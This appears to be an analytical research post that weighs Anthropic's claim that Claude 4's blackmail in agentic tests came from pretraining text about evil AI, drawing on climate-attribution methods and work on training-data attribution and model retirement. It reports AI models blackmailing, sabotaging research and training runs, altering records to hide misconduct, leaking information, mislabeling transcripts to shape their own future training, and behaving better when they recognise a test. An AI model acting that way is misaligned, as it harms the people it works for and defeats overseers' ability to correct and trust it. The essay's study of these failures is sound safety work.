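The researchers started with three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded this kind of behavior by mistake (the bad-incentive explanation). Training for other abilities, such as coding, might have had a harmful side effect (the spillover explanation). Or safety training might have left gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations learned in pretraining (the gap explanation).

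Kutasov and colleagues now think the gap explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model acts on its own with software tools. On their account, the model continued the test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, and its pretraining data included many stories in which the AI behaves badly.

Their first piece of evidence comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This supports the gap explanation, because a model that had learned good conduct as a trait of Claude might not extend it to other characters. It also counts against the bad-incentives explanation, because if safety training had rewarded sabotage, the habit should be strongest under the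 name used in training.

However, the result doesn't rule out the spillover explanation. Training on coding problems could have taught the model to pursue goals ruthlessly under any name, with safety training restraining it only when it played Claude. And the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name can't fully explain the behavior.

### Good actions and good reasons

The researchers next tried to remove the behavior through training. They generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests, kept only the answers in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In another version, they prompted the model to reason about its ethics and values while it wrote the answers, then removed the prompt before training. They also built a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows average misbehavior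 on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with good reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

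All three explanations predict that training on good behavior in similar scenarios should help, so the improvement does not favor any of them. The small size of the first drop is more informative, and it is awkward for the simplest version of the gap explanation. If the model had merely lacked examples of what to do in such situations, ten thousand of them should have fixed most of the problem. About two-thirds of the misbehavior remained. (If each figure comes from a single training run, even the 7-point drop passes the usual 5% test only if runs vary by less than about 2.5 points.)

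The advice data raises a similar difficulty. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of safety training with tools, but the advice data consisted entirely of conversations and worked as well as anything they tried. The model could therefore learn what it was missing without seeing any tools. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

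Another experiment found some direct support for the idea that tools mattered. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet it improved somewhat faster on the tests. The gap explanation predicts this, but the effect was small and the more varied instructions may have contributed to it.

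### Documents, stories and reinforcement learning

A more direct test of the gap explanation is to change what a model expects of AI before it is trained as an assistant. The researchers continued training a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AI characters who act well. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents, although the documents were not about blackmail or similar tests.

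This supports a premise of the gap explanation, that expectations learned from documents can affect what a model does after it has become an assistant. But it doesn't count against either of the other explanations, because enough text about well-behaved AI might outweigh a harmful tendency wherever that tendency came from. The researchers are also unsure which feature of the stories helped. They wrote many of the stories to show characters with good psychological health and believe this was important, but they allow that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

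Only the last piece of evidence directly addresses the two explanations that attribute the problem to post-training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three with constitutional documents and one without, then trained all four with reinforcement learning. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained so, and alignment improved even in the version without the documents. They conclude that neither bad incentives nor spillover caused the problem.

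That inference is reasonable for bad incentives, because if safety training had been rewarding blackmail, more of it should have made the model worse. The inference is much weaker for spillover, the explanation that training in other abilities caused the behavior. The researchers used only exercises meant to make the model harmless, and a run without reinforcement learning on those other abilities can hardly test that explanation.

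The obvious test would be to train one model with the suspected coding exercises and one without, then compare their blackmail rates. Kutasov and colleagues describe this kind of comparison as part of Anthropic's standard process for investigating a fault, but they do not report one for spillover here.

### Aspirin

Training a model on good reasons may reduce blackmail even if the lack of that training didn't cause it. Similarly, a lack of aspirin doesn't cause headaches, but aspirin relieves them by acting on a process that many different things can set off.

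Sometimes a remedy does identify the cause. Vitamin C cures scurvy because a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. But the cure is only part of the evidence, since people also develop scurvy when they stop getting vitamin C. The equivalent test in AI training is to leave out the suspected ingredient and see whether the behavior still appears. Tice and colleagues ran a test of this kind by removing text about AI from pretraining, though on a small model answering multiple-choice questions.

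Anthropic's experiments offer another reason to be cautious about inferring a cause from a successful fix. Ethical advice about other people's dilemmas, good reasons, constitutional documents and unused tools all helped. If each success revealed a cause, the blackmail would have had at least four causes.

A fix may also hide a fault without removing it. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues cite this as a fix that made the pictures more diverse but left the model's bias unchanged. In a milder case at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

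A fix can work even when nobody knows what caused the behavior, just as doctors had useful treatments long before they knew about germs. Someone who only wants a safer model may therefore reasonably not care about the cause. But a developer who is wrong about it may remove the wrong part of the training process for the next model, and won't know which other behaviors the real cause is affecting.

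### From the technical post to the headline

Anthropic's public statements were more specific about the cause than its experiments justify. In the post for general readers, Anthropic reduced the three explanations to two. Either post-training had encouraged the behavior through misaligned rewards, or it came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. This leaves little room for spillover, since a well-designed reward for solving coding problems can still have bad side effects.

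The technical post said only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. On X, the company went further, saying it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Reporters then shortened the claim again, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

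The accounts of post-training also differ slightly. Kutasov and colleagues write that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in the version without constitutional documents. The general post says that in a scaled-down run the misalignment rate fell slightly and soon leveled off. According to the statement on X, post-training at the time was making the behavior neither worse nor better. All three are compatible with the main claim that post-training did not make the behavior worse, but someone who read only the X statement would not learn that it had helped.

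Simon Lermen criticized the company's claim in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026). "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. Lermen accepts that characters in the pretraining data influence how models behave, but objects that attributing the blackmail to "text about evil AI" is a much stronger claim than attributing it to "pretraining", because the model could have learned it from stories about people, such as an employee who doesn't want to lose their job.

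One commenter replied that the positive stories are evidence about the cause, because they show that expectations from pretraining can survive ordinary post-training and affect behavior. Lermen had noted that ethical advice worked better than stories, which seemed to undercut the emphasis on fiction. The commenter pointed out that the best fix need not address the cause, so blackmail could come from fiction even if something else fixes it most efficiently. This answers the objection to Anthropic's claim, but it also weakens Anthropic's evidence for that claim.

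Lermen answered with two other theories that fit the same results. In one, the model follows the logic of the plot. It was trained on many stories in which one person blackmails another, and the affair is the kind of detail that a story includes so that it can be used later. In the other, reinforcement learning gave the model a weak drive for power, and the model used blackmail to pursue it. In both cases, a large number of positive stories could simply have overwhelmed the original tendency.

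### Testing one suspect at a time

The IPCC's standard requires an explanation to fit the evidence and plausible alternatives not to fit it. Climate scientists learned the importance of the second requirement partly from arguments about the sun. In *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human Influence on Climate*, Allen, Pall and colleagues (2007) describe how rescaling an estimate of past solar output to match the temperature record can produce an impressive fit, which seems to leave little for human influence to explain. But starting with human influence gives an equally impressive fit that leaves little for the sun to explain. Because the answer depends on which cause the analyst tries first, the only fair procedure is to fit all of them together.

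The experiment with documents and stories has the same weakness. It shows that changing a model's expectations of AI can account for a large change in blackmail, but similar experiments on other possible causes might work just as well. By the IPCC's standard, it is well established that Claude 4's safety training failed to prevent the blackmail. The claim that the tendency came from pretraining has fair support, mainly because post-training for harmlessness did not make it worse. There is little support for the narrower claim that it came from text about evil AI, because nobody has tested that text against the alternatives.

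Some of the missing tests would need few resources. Researchers could give a base model the same story with a human employee facing dismissal in place of the AI. If the employee turns to blackmail about as often, the model does not need text about evil AI to continue the plot that way. Researchers could also write two sets of positive stories, one about AI and one about people, and compare how well each works. Ruling out spillover would need more resources, because it requires repeating part of reinforcement learning without the suspected exercises.

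### How much likelier, or how it happened

"Caused by" has a second ambiguity, which no list of possible causes can remove. Allen and colleagues write that they would all accept both that human influence played a substantial role in causing the 2003 European heat wave and that it is impossible in principle to attribute any single weather event to human influence. The two statements are compatible because "causing" means making the event more likely, whereas "attribute" means showing that the event would not have happened otherwise.

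They compare this to a loaded die. If the loading doubles the odds of a six and the die comes up six, the loading contributed to the risk, but it would make no sense to say that three of the six dots came from the loading and three from chance.

The usual measure of such a contribution is the fraction of attributable risk, or FAR:

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of the event in the world as it is, and p₀ is its probability with the suspected cause removed and everything else the same. For the heat wave, Allen and colleagues define the event as a summer in southern Europe more than 1.6°C above the average for 1961–1990. With human influence, the chance of such a summer in 2003 was about 1%. Without it, the most likely figure was about 0.15%, which gives

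FAR = 1 − 0.15/1 = 0.85

Human influence probably made the event more than six times as likely, but the estimate is uncertain, and the analysis showed only that values below 0.5 were unlikely. The summer was 2.3°C above average, but the researchers set the threshold lower, just above the previous record, to limit selection bias.

An FAR of 0.85 means that 85% of the risk of such extreme heat is attributable to human influence, not 85% of the heat itself. Human influence had raised expected summer temperatures in the region by only about 0.5°C, but a small shift in the average can greatly increase the chance of an extreme. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (Risser, Ombadi and Wehner, 2024) explains that studies of this kind estimate how the likelihood or severity of a class of events has changed, not whether climate change "caused" one of them.

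The formula also works for AI behavior, but p₀ is hard to choose when the proposed cause is a gap in training. Climate scientists can specify a world without the extra greenhouse gases, but the effect of filling a gap depends on what fills it. If Claude had also been trained on examples of good actions, its misbehavior rate would have been 15% instead of 22%, which gives a FAR of 0.32. If it had been trained on ethical advice instead, the rate would have been about 1%, which gives a FAR of 0.95. We cannot tell from the experiments which figure measures the effect of the gap, because that depends on what training one thinks the model should have had.

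### One death by horse kick

Some people want to know how a particular event came about, which a change in risk does not explain. Lloyd and Shepherd illustrate this with famous figures on Prussian cavalrymen killed by horse kicks. Over twenty years, the number of deaths per unit closely followed the pattern expected from chance. Chance was a good enough explanation for an army planning for losses. But each death also involved a particular horse and man, and a commanding officer could probably have told the family what might have prevented it.

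Climate scientists study single events with what they call storylines, in which they take some of the circumstances as given and ask what climate change added. In the southern summer of 2013–14, for example, a stationary area of high pressure cut off the moisture that normally brings the monsoon to part of South America, and heat waves and drought followed. In a storyline, scientists take the high pressure as given and estimate how much hotter or drier climate change made the result. As Risser and colleagues note, this does not show how much climate change altered the event's probability.

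Storylines are easier to construct than to check. Lloyd and Shepherd warn of "just-so stories", in which someone explains an event with a theory that had an even chance of getting the direction right. Scientists have about two dozen competing theories of why storm tracks move toward the poles as the planet warms.

AI researchers face the same choice when they trace a behavior to its training data, because the effect that data tends to have under a training procedure can differ from its effect in one run. One reason, as Biderman and colleagues point out, is that data has more influence on a model when it comes late in training. If a story about blackmail happens to fall in the last hour of a run, it may affect that model a good deal. Across many runs with the data in a different order, the story would usually come earlier and have less effect. Two researchers could therefore disagree about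 the size of the story's effect and both be right, if one means the effect in that run and the other means the average over many runs.

Anthropic's experiments are about tendencies: they show how different kinds of data change the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4 and some smaller models. The phrase "the original source of the behavior" sounds like a historical claim, which would need a storyline to support it. To establish that claim, researchers would need to trace the blackmail in a Claude 4 model back to particular text in that model's pretraining.

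### Attribution scores that change between draws

Tracing a behavior to the data that caused it is difficult even when the researcher planted that data. Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal first used ten examples, shown repeatedly, to teach the model to respond to a made-up word, "frobnitz", with another, "QZXBT". Then, early in reinforcement learning, Nautiyal gave a bonus to some of the answers containing QZXBT.

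Training again without those answers is the most reliable way to find out whether they mattered. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal did this with three seeds, and the model's use of QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers at random changed nothing with any seed. The bonus therefore caused part of the habit, although the original ten examples accounted for some of it too.

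Retraining a large model for every suspected answer would take too much compute, so researchers usually estimate influence from gradients. An answer's gradient describes how training on it would change each of the model's weights. If that change points in the same direction as the change that would make QZXBT more likely, the method counts the answer as contributing to the habit.

These methods were four to five times as good as chance at picking out the answers that had earned a bonus, but so was a much cruder method that ranked answers by the size of their gradients and ignored QZXBT. Both approaches identified the steps at which the model was learning something, but not which answers within those steps were responsible.

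A finer test used new answers written by the partly trained model. It measured how often each method ranked an answer containing QZXBT above an answer from the same group that lacked it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fluent answers tended to rank higher whether or not the method worked, so Nautiyal corrected for fluency.

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
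| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Only the size of the gradient seemed to carry information with seed 0, and only its direction with seed 1. When the seed-1 model wrote a new batch of answers with its weights unchanged, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is too close to guessing to count as a success. A researcher with only one of these batches would have reported that the method worked or failed on this model depending on which batch it was.

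These results come from one small model and one artificial habit, and the finer test covered only one of the gradient methods. The habit may also be unusually easy to define, because a tendency such as flattery has no single word to look for. Nautiyal found a more promising signal in the gradients of the QZXBT text alone, which pointed in the expected direction with all three seeds. Methods that examine individual words may therefore do better than methods that score whole answers.

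Climate scientists also distinguish between intervention and prediction as sources of evidence. Risser and colleagues describe one family of studies that removes a suspected cause in a simulation, and another that tests whether the suspected cause helps predict the observations. The predictive studies are quick and need no climate model, but their results can be wrong if something else varies with the suspected cause. Gradient size and fluency similarly distorted the results of the attribution methods, while retraining without the suspect data gave a clear result.

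A developer with saved copies of a model could run that kind of test on an actual training history by returning to a copy saved just before the model trained on the suspected data and continuing without that data. Repeating the training from that copy with several seeds would show how often the behavior appears with and without the data. This works better late in training, because early on even a tiny change can change the course of training.

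## A system that changes with every release

Tracing a behavior through a model's training takes time, and the developer may replace the model before anyone finishes. Climate scientists do not have this problem, because the Earth they studied in 1990 is the one they study now. The difference leads to an argument against the climate comparison:

1. The climate record grows every year while the physics behind it stays the same, so evidence about causes accumulates.
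2. Each AI release has new weights, which its developer usually produced with a changed recipe, so it is a new system.
3. Measurements of a new release therefore do not add to the measurements of the old one.
4. Researchers often need longer to confirm a finding and trace its cause than a release stays current.

If all of this is right, many findings about a release expire before anyone can confirm them.

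Climate scientists can measure a trend more precisely by waiting for more data. If each year's fluctuation were independent of the last, the margin of error on a steady trend would be inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 1.5, so extending a record from 30 to 60 years would divide the margin by 2.8. Real fluctuations can last for decades, which reduces the gain, but a climate scientist with a doubtful result can still expect later years to help settle it. An AI researcher can collect more answers from the same model, but answers from its successor are evidence about a different system.

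AI research also lags behind model releases. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies chosen for variety rather than at random. When a study appeared, the newest model it tested was a median of 281 days old. In 35 of the studies, at least one tested model already had a successor, and only three clearly repeated any tests on a successor. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports a longer delay in medicine. By the second quarter of 2026, the newest model named in a medical study had been out for about 18 months on average.

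An old result is still true of the model that researchers tested, as Iacono points out, but it supports fewer conclusions about other models. If one model scored 68% on a test in September 2024, the general claim that "language models score 68%" may be false within months. Gringras (2026) estimates in *Frontier Lag* that about half of the abstracts of papers testing language models make this broader kind of claim, stating their conclusions in terms of "AI" in general.

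Iacono expects that rankings and claims about what AI cannot do will become outdated fastest, and that findings about how people use AI will last longer. Findings about why models fail vary more in how long they last, since a pattern of errors may persist even when the error rate changes. Nobody has yet tested these proposed categories.

### Blackmail and goblins

Outside researchers may have little time to check an explanation of a model's behavior before a company retires the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues published their explanation of the blackmail behavior on May 8, 2026, after Anthropic had announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4, the model with the highest reported blackmail rate. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired it on June 15, which gave other researchers 38 days to check the explanation on that model.

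Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in that test, but by then every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, had scored zero, Kutasov and colleagues report. The 96% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a current Claude model would blackmail someone. It is still evidence that safety training based on conversations can fail when a model acts on its own with tools, which matters to any developer who trains models that way.

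The zeros do not all have the same explanation. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but no other released model, on scenarios similar to the test. Haiku 4.5's zero may therefore reflect only that training. Opus 4.5's zero is better evidence of a general improvement, though Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result on their current tests does not guarantee safe behavior elsewhere.

A finding about one model can remain useful when the next model inherits the cause, as happened with the goblins in OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose again with that model. The explanation still applied to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's researchers knew what to remove before training later models.

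A model with new weights is therefore not necessarily a new system. The blackmail rate for Anthropic's models went out of date because the company changed its training, but the goblin explanation stayed relevant to GPT-5.5 because creature words had also entered that model's fine-tuning data.

### Related failures in newer models

A behavior can also disappear from one test while similar behavior appears in others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures by placing newer models in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model could sabotage a training run it objected to. In another, it worked for a company founder who was hiding from investors a payment to himself.

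In a separate test, a model had to judge whether another model had followed instructions. The other model had refused, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But the judge was told that its developer would use examples with that label to train future models not to behave that way. The table gives some of the results.

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Another Claude model | A model from another developer |
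|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging the training run | 0 of 20 | Opus 4.6: 0 of 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11 of 20 |
| Interfering with the run but admitting it | 5 of 20 | Opus 4.6: 13 of 20 | Kimi K2.6: 10 of 20 |
| Altering records that showed the founder's misconduct | 1 of 20 | Opus 4.6: 8 of 20 | DeepSeek V4: 20 of 20 |
| Leaking confidential information | 0 of 20 | Opus 4.7: 3 of 20 | GPT-5.4: 1 of 20 |
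| Giving the wrong label | 74% of 90 | Mythos Preview: 86% of 90 | GPT-5.5: 11% of 90 |

The mislabeling result is the best evidence that a related problem remains in newer Claude models. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the developer would train against the "compliant" examples instead, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts and the correct labels had not changed, so the stated use of the labels must have caused most of the errors. A stricter definition of compliance also raised Opus 4.8's accuracy, to 92%.

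These figures cannot show whether Claude models have become better or worse since Opus 4, because the comparison did not include it. They also cannot support a ranking of developers. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario that would make that model fail. The samples are also small, and by the method they use for their error bars, a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate as high as 16%.

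When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate on the original test rose from 0% to about 7%. Suppressing those representations might have affected the model in other ways, but the result suggests that part of the improvement depended on the model recognizing that it was being tested.

Comparing generations properly requires the same scenarios each time, and Lynch and colleagues say the next step is to create a fixed, shared set.

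### Four changes between two releases

Even with a fixed test, a series of releases would differ from a temperature record. The Earth's response to a forcing stays much the same from one year to the next, and the forcings follow different courses, which helps a regression separate their effects. Carbon dioxide rises steadily, while a volcano cools the planet for a year or two. An AI developer, by contrast, changes many ingredients at once, often in the same direction each time.

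Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic introduced documents about Claude's constitution, examples of ethical advice and more varied safety exercises. It also made what Kutasov and colleagues call more prosaic improvements to its data, training environments and rewards. Researchers cannot tell from the drop in blackmail between the two models how much each change contributed.

Suppose that a developer makes four changes between two releases: new pretraining text, a larger model, a new reward and new fine-tuning examples. On a fixed test, deception falls from 12% to 6%. If the effects of the changes add, then

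a + b + c + d = −6

where each letter is the effect of one change in percentage points. One equation cannot determine four unknowns. The new reward might account for the whole drop, or it might have raised deception by 4 points while the other changes lowered it by 10. In that case, a developer who credited the reward would keep the one harmful change.

If the effects add, five models are enough. The developer already has the old and new releases and needs three more models, each built from the old recipe with one of the first three changes. Comparing each of these with the old release gives estimates of a, b and c, and d is what remains of the 6-point drop. The estimate of d is the least precise because it combines the noise in all five models. Its standard error is about 2.8 (√8) times the standard deviation between runs, compared with about 1.4 times for the other three.

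If the changes interact, the developer can draw a badly wrong conclusion from the same five models. Suppose the new text and the new reward have no effect separately but together remove all 6 points. The three extra models would each score 12%, so the developer would conclude that a, b and c are zero and credit the whole improvement to the fine-tuning examples, which did nothing. Measuring every possible interaction would take 2⁴ = 16 models.

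These counts assume one run of each recipe. If runs of one recipe vary by 4 points, as in the earlier example, detecting a 6-point difference takes about ten runs of each recipe, or 160 runs for all sixteen. Detecting a 1.5-point difference would take about 150 runs of each recipe.

Climate scientists also need to separate several causes, but they have more reason to assume that the effects add up. *Improving the estimation of human climate influence by selecting appropriate forcing simulations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites tests that found this assumption generally valid for average and extreme temperatures, from regional to global scales. Many earlier studies had to estimate the effect of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, by subtraction, but a newer set of climate simulations includes runs with aerosols alone. AI developers could likewise train small models that each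 include one planned change, though the results might not carry over to the full-sized model.

### What one model passes to the next

A language model's output can also become training data for its successor and change how the successor behaves. This has no counterpart in the climate. One year's weather affects the next, mainly through heat stored in the ocean, but a warm year does not change how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation.

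OpenAI describes this as one way the goblin habit could have spread. The same habit in three successive models may then look like three confirmations of a cause, even if it arose once by accident and the developer copied it into the next two. The habit can also continue after the developer removes the original cause, so its persistence would not show that the developer had blamed the wrong reward. Biderman and colleagues raise a similar concern about social bias, which might grow through feedback or become harder to detect as developers use more synthetic text.

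Published tests can also enter later training data. A model trained on descriptions of the blackmail test might recognize the test and behave well, or it might learn the plot and follow it. Either way, a change in its score could come from publicity about the test instead of changes in safety training.

Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained these models before it published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have contained anything about it. Researchers cannot assume the same about models whose pretraining data includes text written after the study was published.

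The shared scenarios that Lynch and colleagues want would therefore be most useful if researchers kept some of them private. Publishing them all would let anyone check the test but would make later models' scores harder to interpret. Climate scientists don't face this tradeoff, because publishing temperature readings doesn't affect later temperatures.

### Testing an old model again

AI researchers can partly make up for all this by testing old models again, as long as someone has kept the weights. If a researcher thinks of a better blackmail test in 2030, Anthropic could run it on Opus 4 and find out how that model would have behaved. Climate scientists cannot go back and take temperature measurements that nobody took in 1850.

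Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

However, keeping a model's weights does not give outsiders access to them. Several models that matter to the two investigations are already unavailable or soon will be.

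| Model | Why researchers might want it | Public access through the developer's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail rate of up to 96% | Ended June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Used to test fixes for blackmail | Ended June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blackmail rose when researchers suppressed its awareness of tests | Ended November 30, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Scored zero without training on similar scenarios | Due to end January 22, 2027 |
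| GPT-5.1 | Early rise in goblin mentions | Due to end April 1, 2027 |

(An API is the interface through which other programs use a model. Some cloud companies that offer Claude models set their own retirement dates.)

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models prevents researchers from making comparisons, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use the model and that others can request access through the API. Anthropic does not commit to this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it runs.

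OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity afterwards. OpenAI does not promise in its published retirement policy to preserve weights or give researchers access. In January 2027, it will also close self-service fine-tuning to existing customers, ending one way for outsiders to run training experiments on its models.

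Researchers who still have access to a model may be testing a different system under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant after release. In January 2026, the company accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at one setting in ChatGPT, and it restored the earlier level on February 4. A researcher who compared answers from December and January could have mistaken that error for a change in the model itself.

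Some changes are harder to notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 hosted versions of models every hour for more than four months. They repeatedly sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the answer. These probabilities varied slightly even when nothing seemed to have changed, so the researchers looked for shifts far outside each service's usual range.

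Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not disclosed. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None affected the 19 versions that OpenAI hosted. In the climate sense, this is detection without attribution, because the method cannot distinguish a change to the model from a change to the hardware or software. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

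Researchers can avoid this by downloading a model's published weights and running their own copy. For closed models, they depend on the developer to keep both the weights and the settings available. Anthropic, for example, removed the temperature setting from its newest API version in October 2026, so researchers using that version can't repeat an experiment at temperature zero.

### Findings that outlast a generation

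Climate scientists replace their models too, and the main attribution findings have survived. Most studies in the decade before 2021 used a collection of simulations called CMIP5. Li, Wang and colleagues used its successor, CMIP6, and estimated that greenhouse gases had warmed the land by 1.4 to 2.3°C since the late nineteenth century. Aerosols had offset 0.2 to 1.2°C of this, and the observed warming was about 1.5°C. The new simulations changed the best way to separate the causes, but greenhouse gases remained the main cause.

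Agreement between CMIP5 and CMIP6 strengthens a conclusion about the Earth because both attempt to describe it. This does not fully answer the objection about AI, because Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.8 are two different systems that researchers want to explain. A result from one cannot confirm a result about the other unless the same explanation applies to both.

Biderman and colleagues propose looking in the training process for explanations that hold across releases. They argue that an account of how training produces a behavior can apply to any model the process produces. For example, early in training, language models' predictions first reflect how common individual words are, then which pairs of words occur together, and then longer sequences. This pattern holds across models of different sizes and designs, so a new release does not make it obsolete.

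How long an explanation stays accurate also depends on how specific it is. Biderman and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the general mechanism by which models performed a task was consistent across sizes and stages of training, but the individual neurons involved varied considerably. An explanation that described the mechanism would therefore have stayed accurate longer than one that named particular neurons.

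This approach would work on deception or blackmail only if the relation between an ingredient and its effect stayed stable, or changed predictably, as models grow. The training method would also have to remain similar enough for the explanation to apply. If a developer replaces one form of post-training with another, a finding about the process can become outdated, just as a finding about a model can. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every Claude model they released from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

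Developers could gather that evidence by repeating one small experiment with each generation. For example, they could train each new model with and without the same set of documents and measure the difference on the same private test. If the difference stayed about the same over several generations, they would have a reason to expect it in the next one. If it changed, they would learn that the old estimate no longer held before relying on it for another release.
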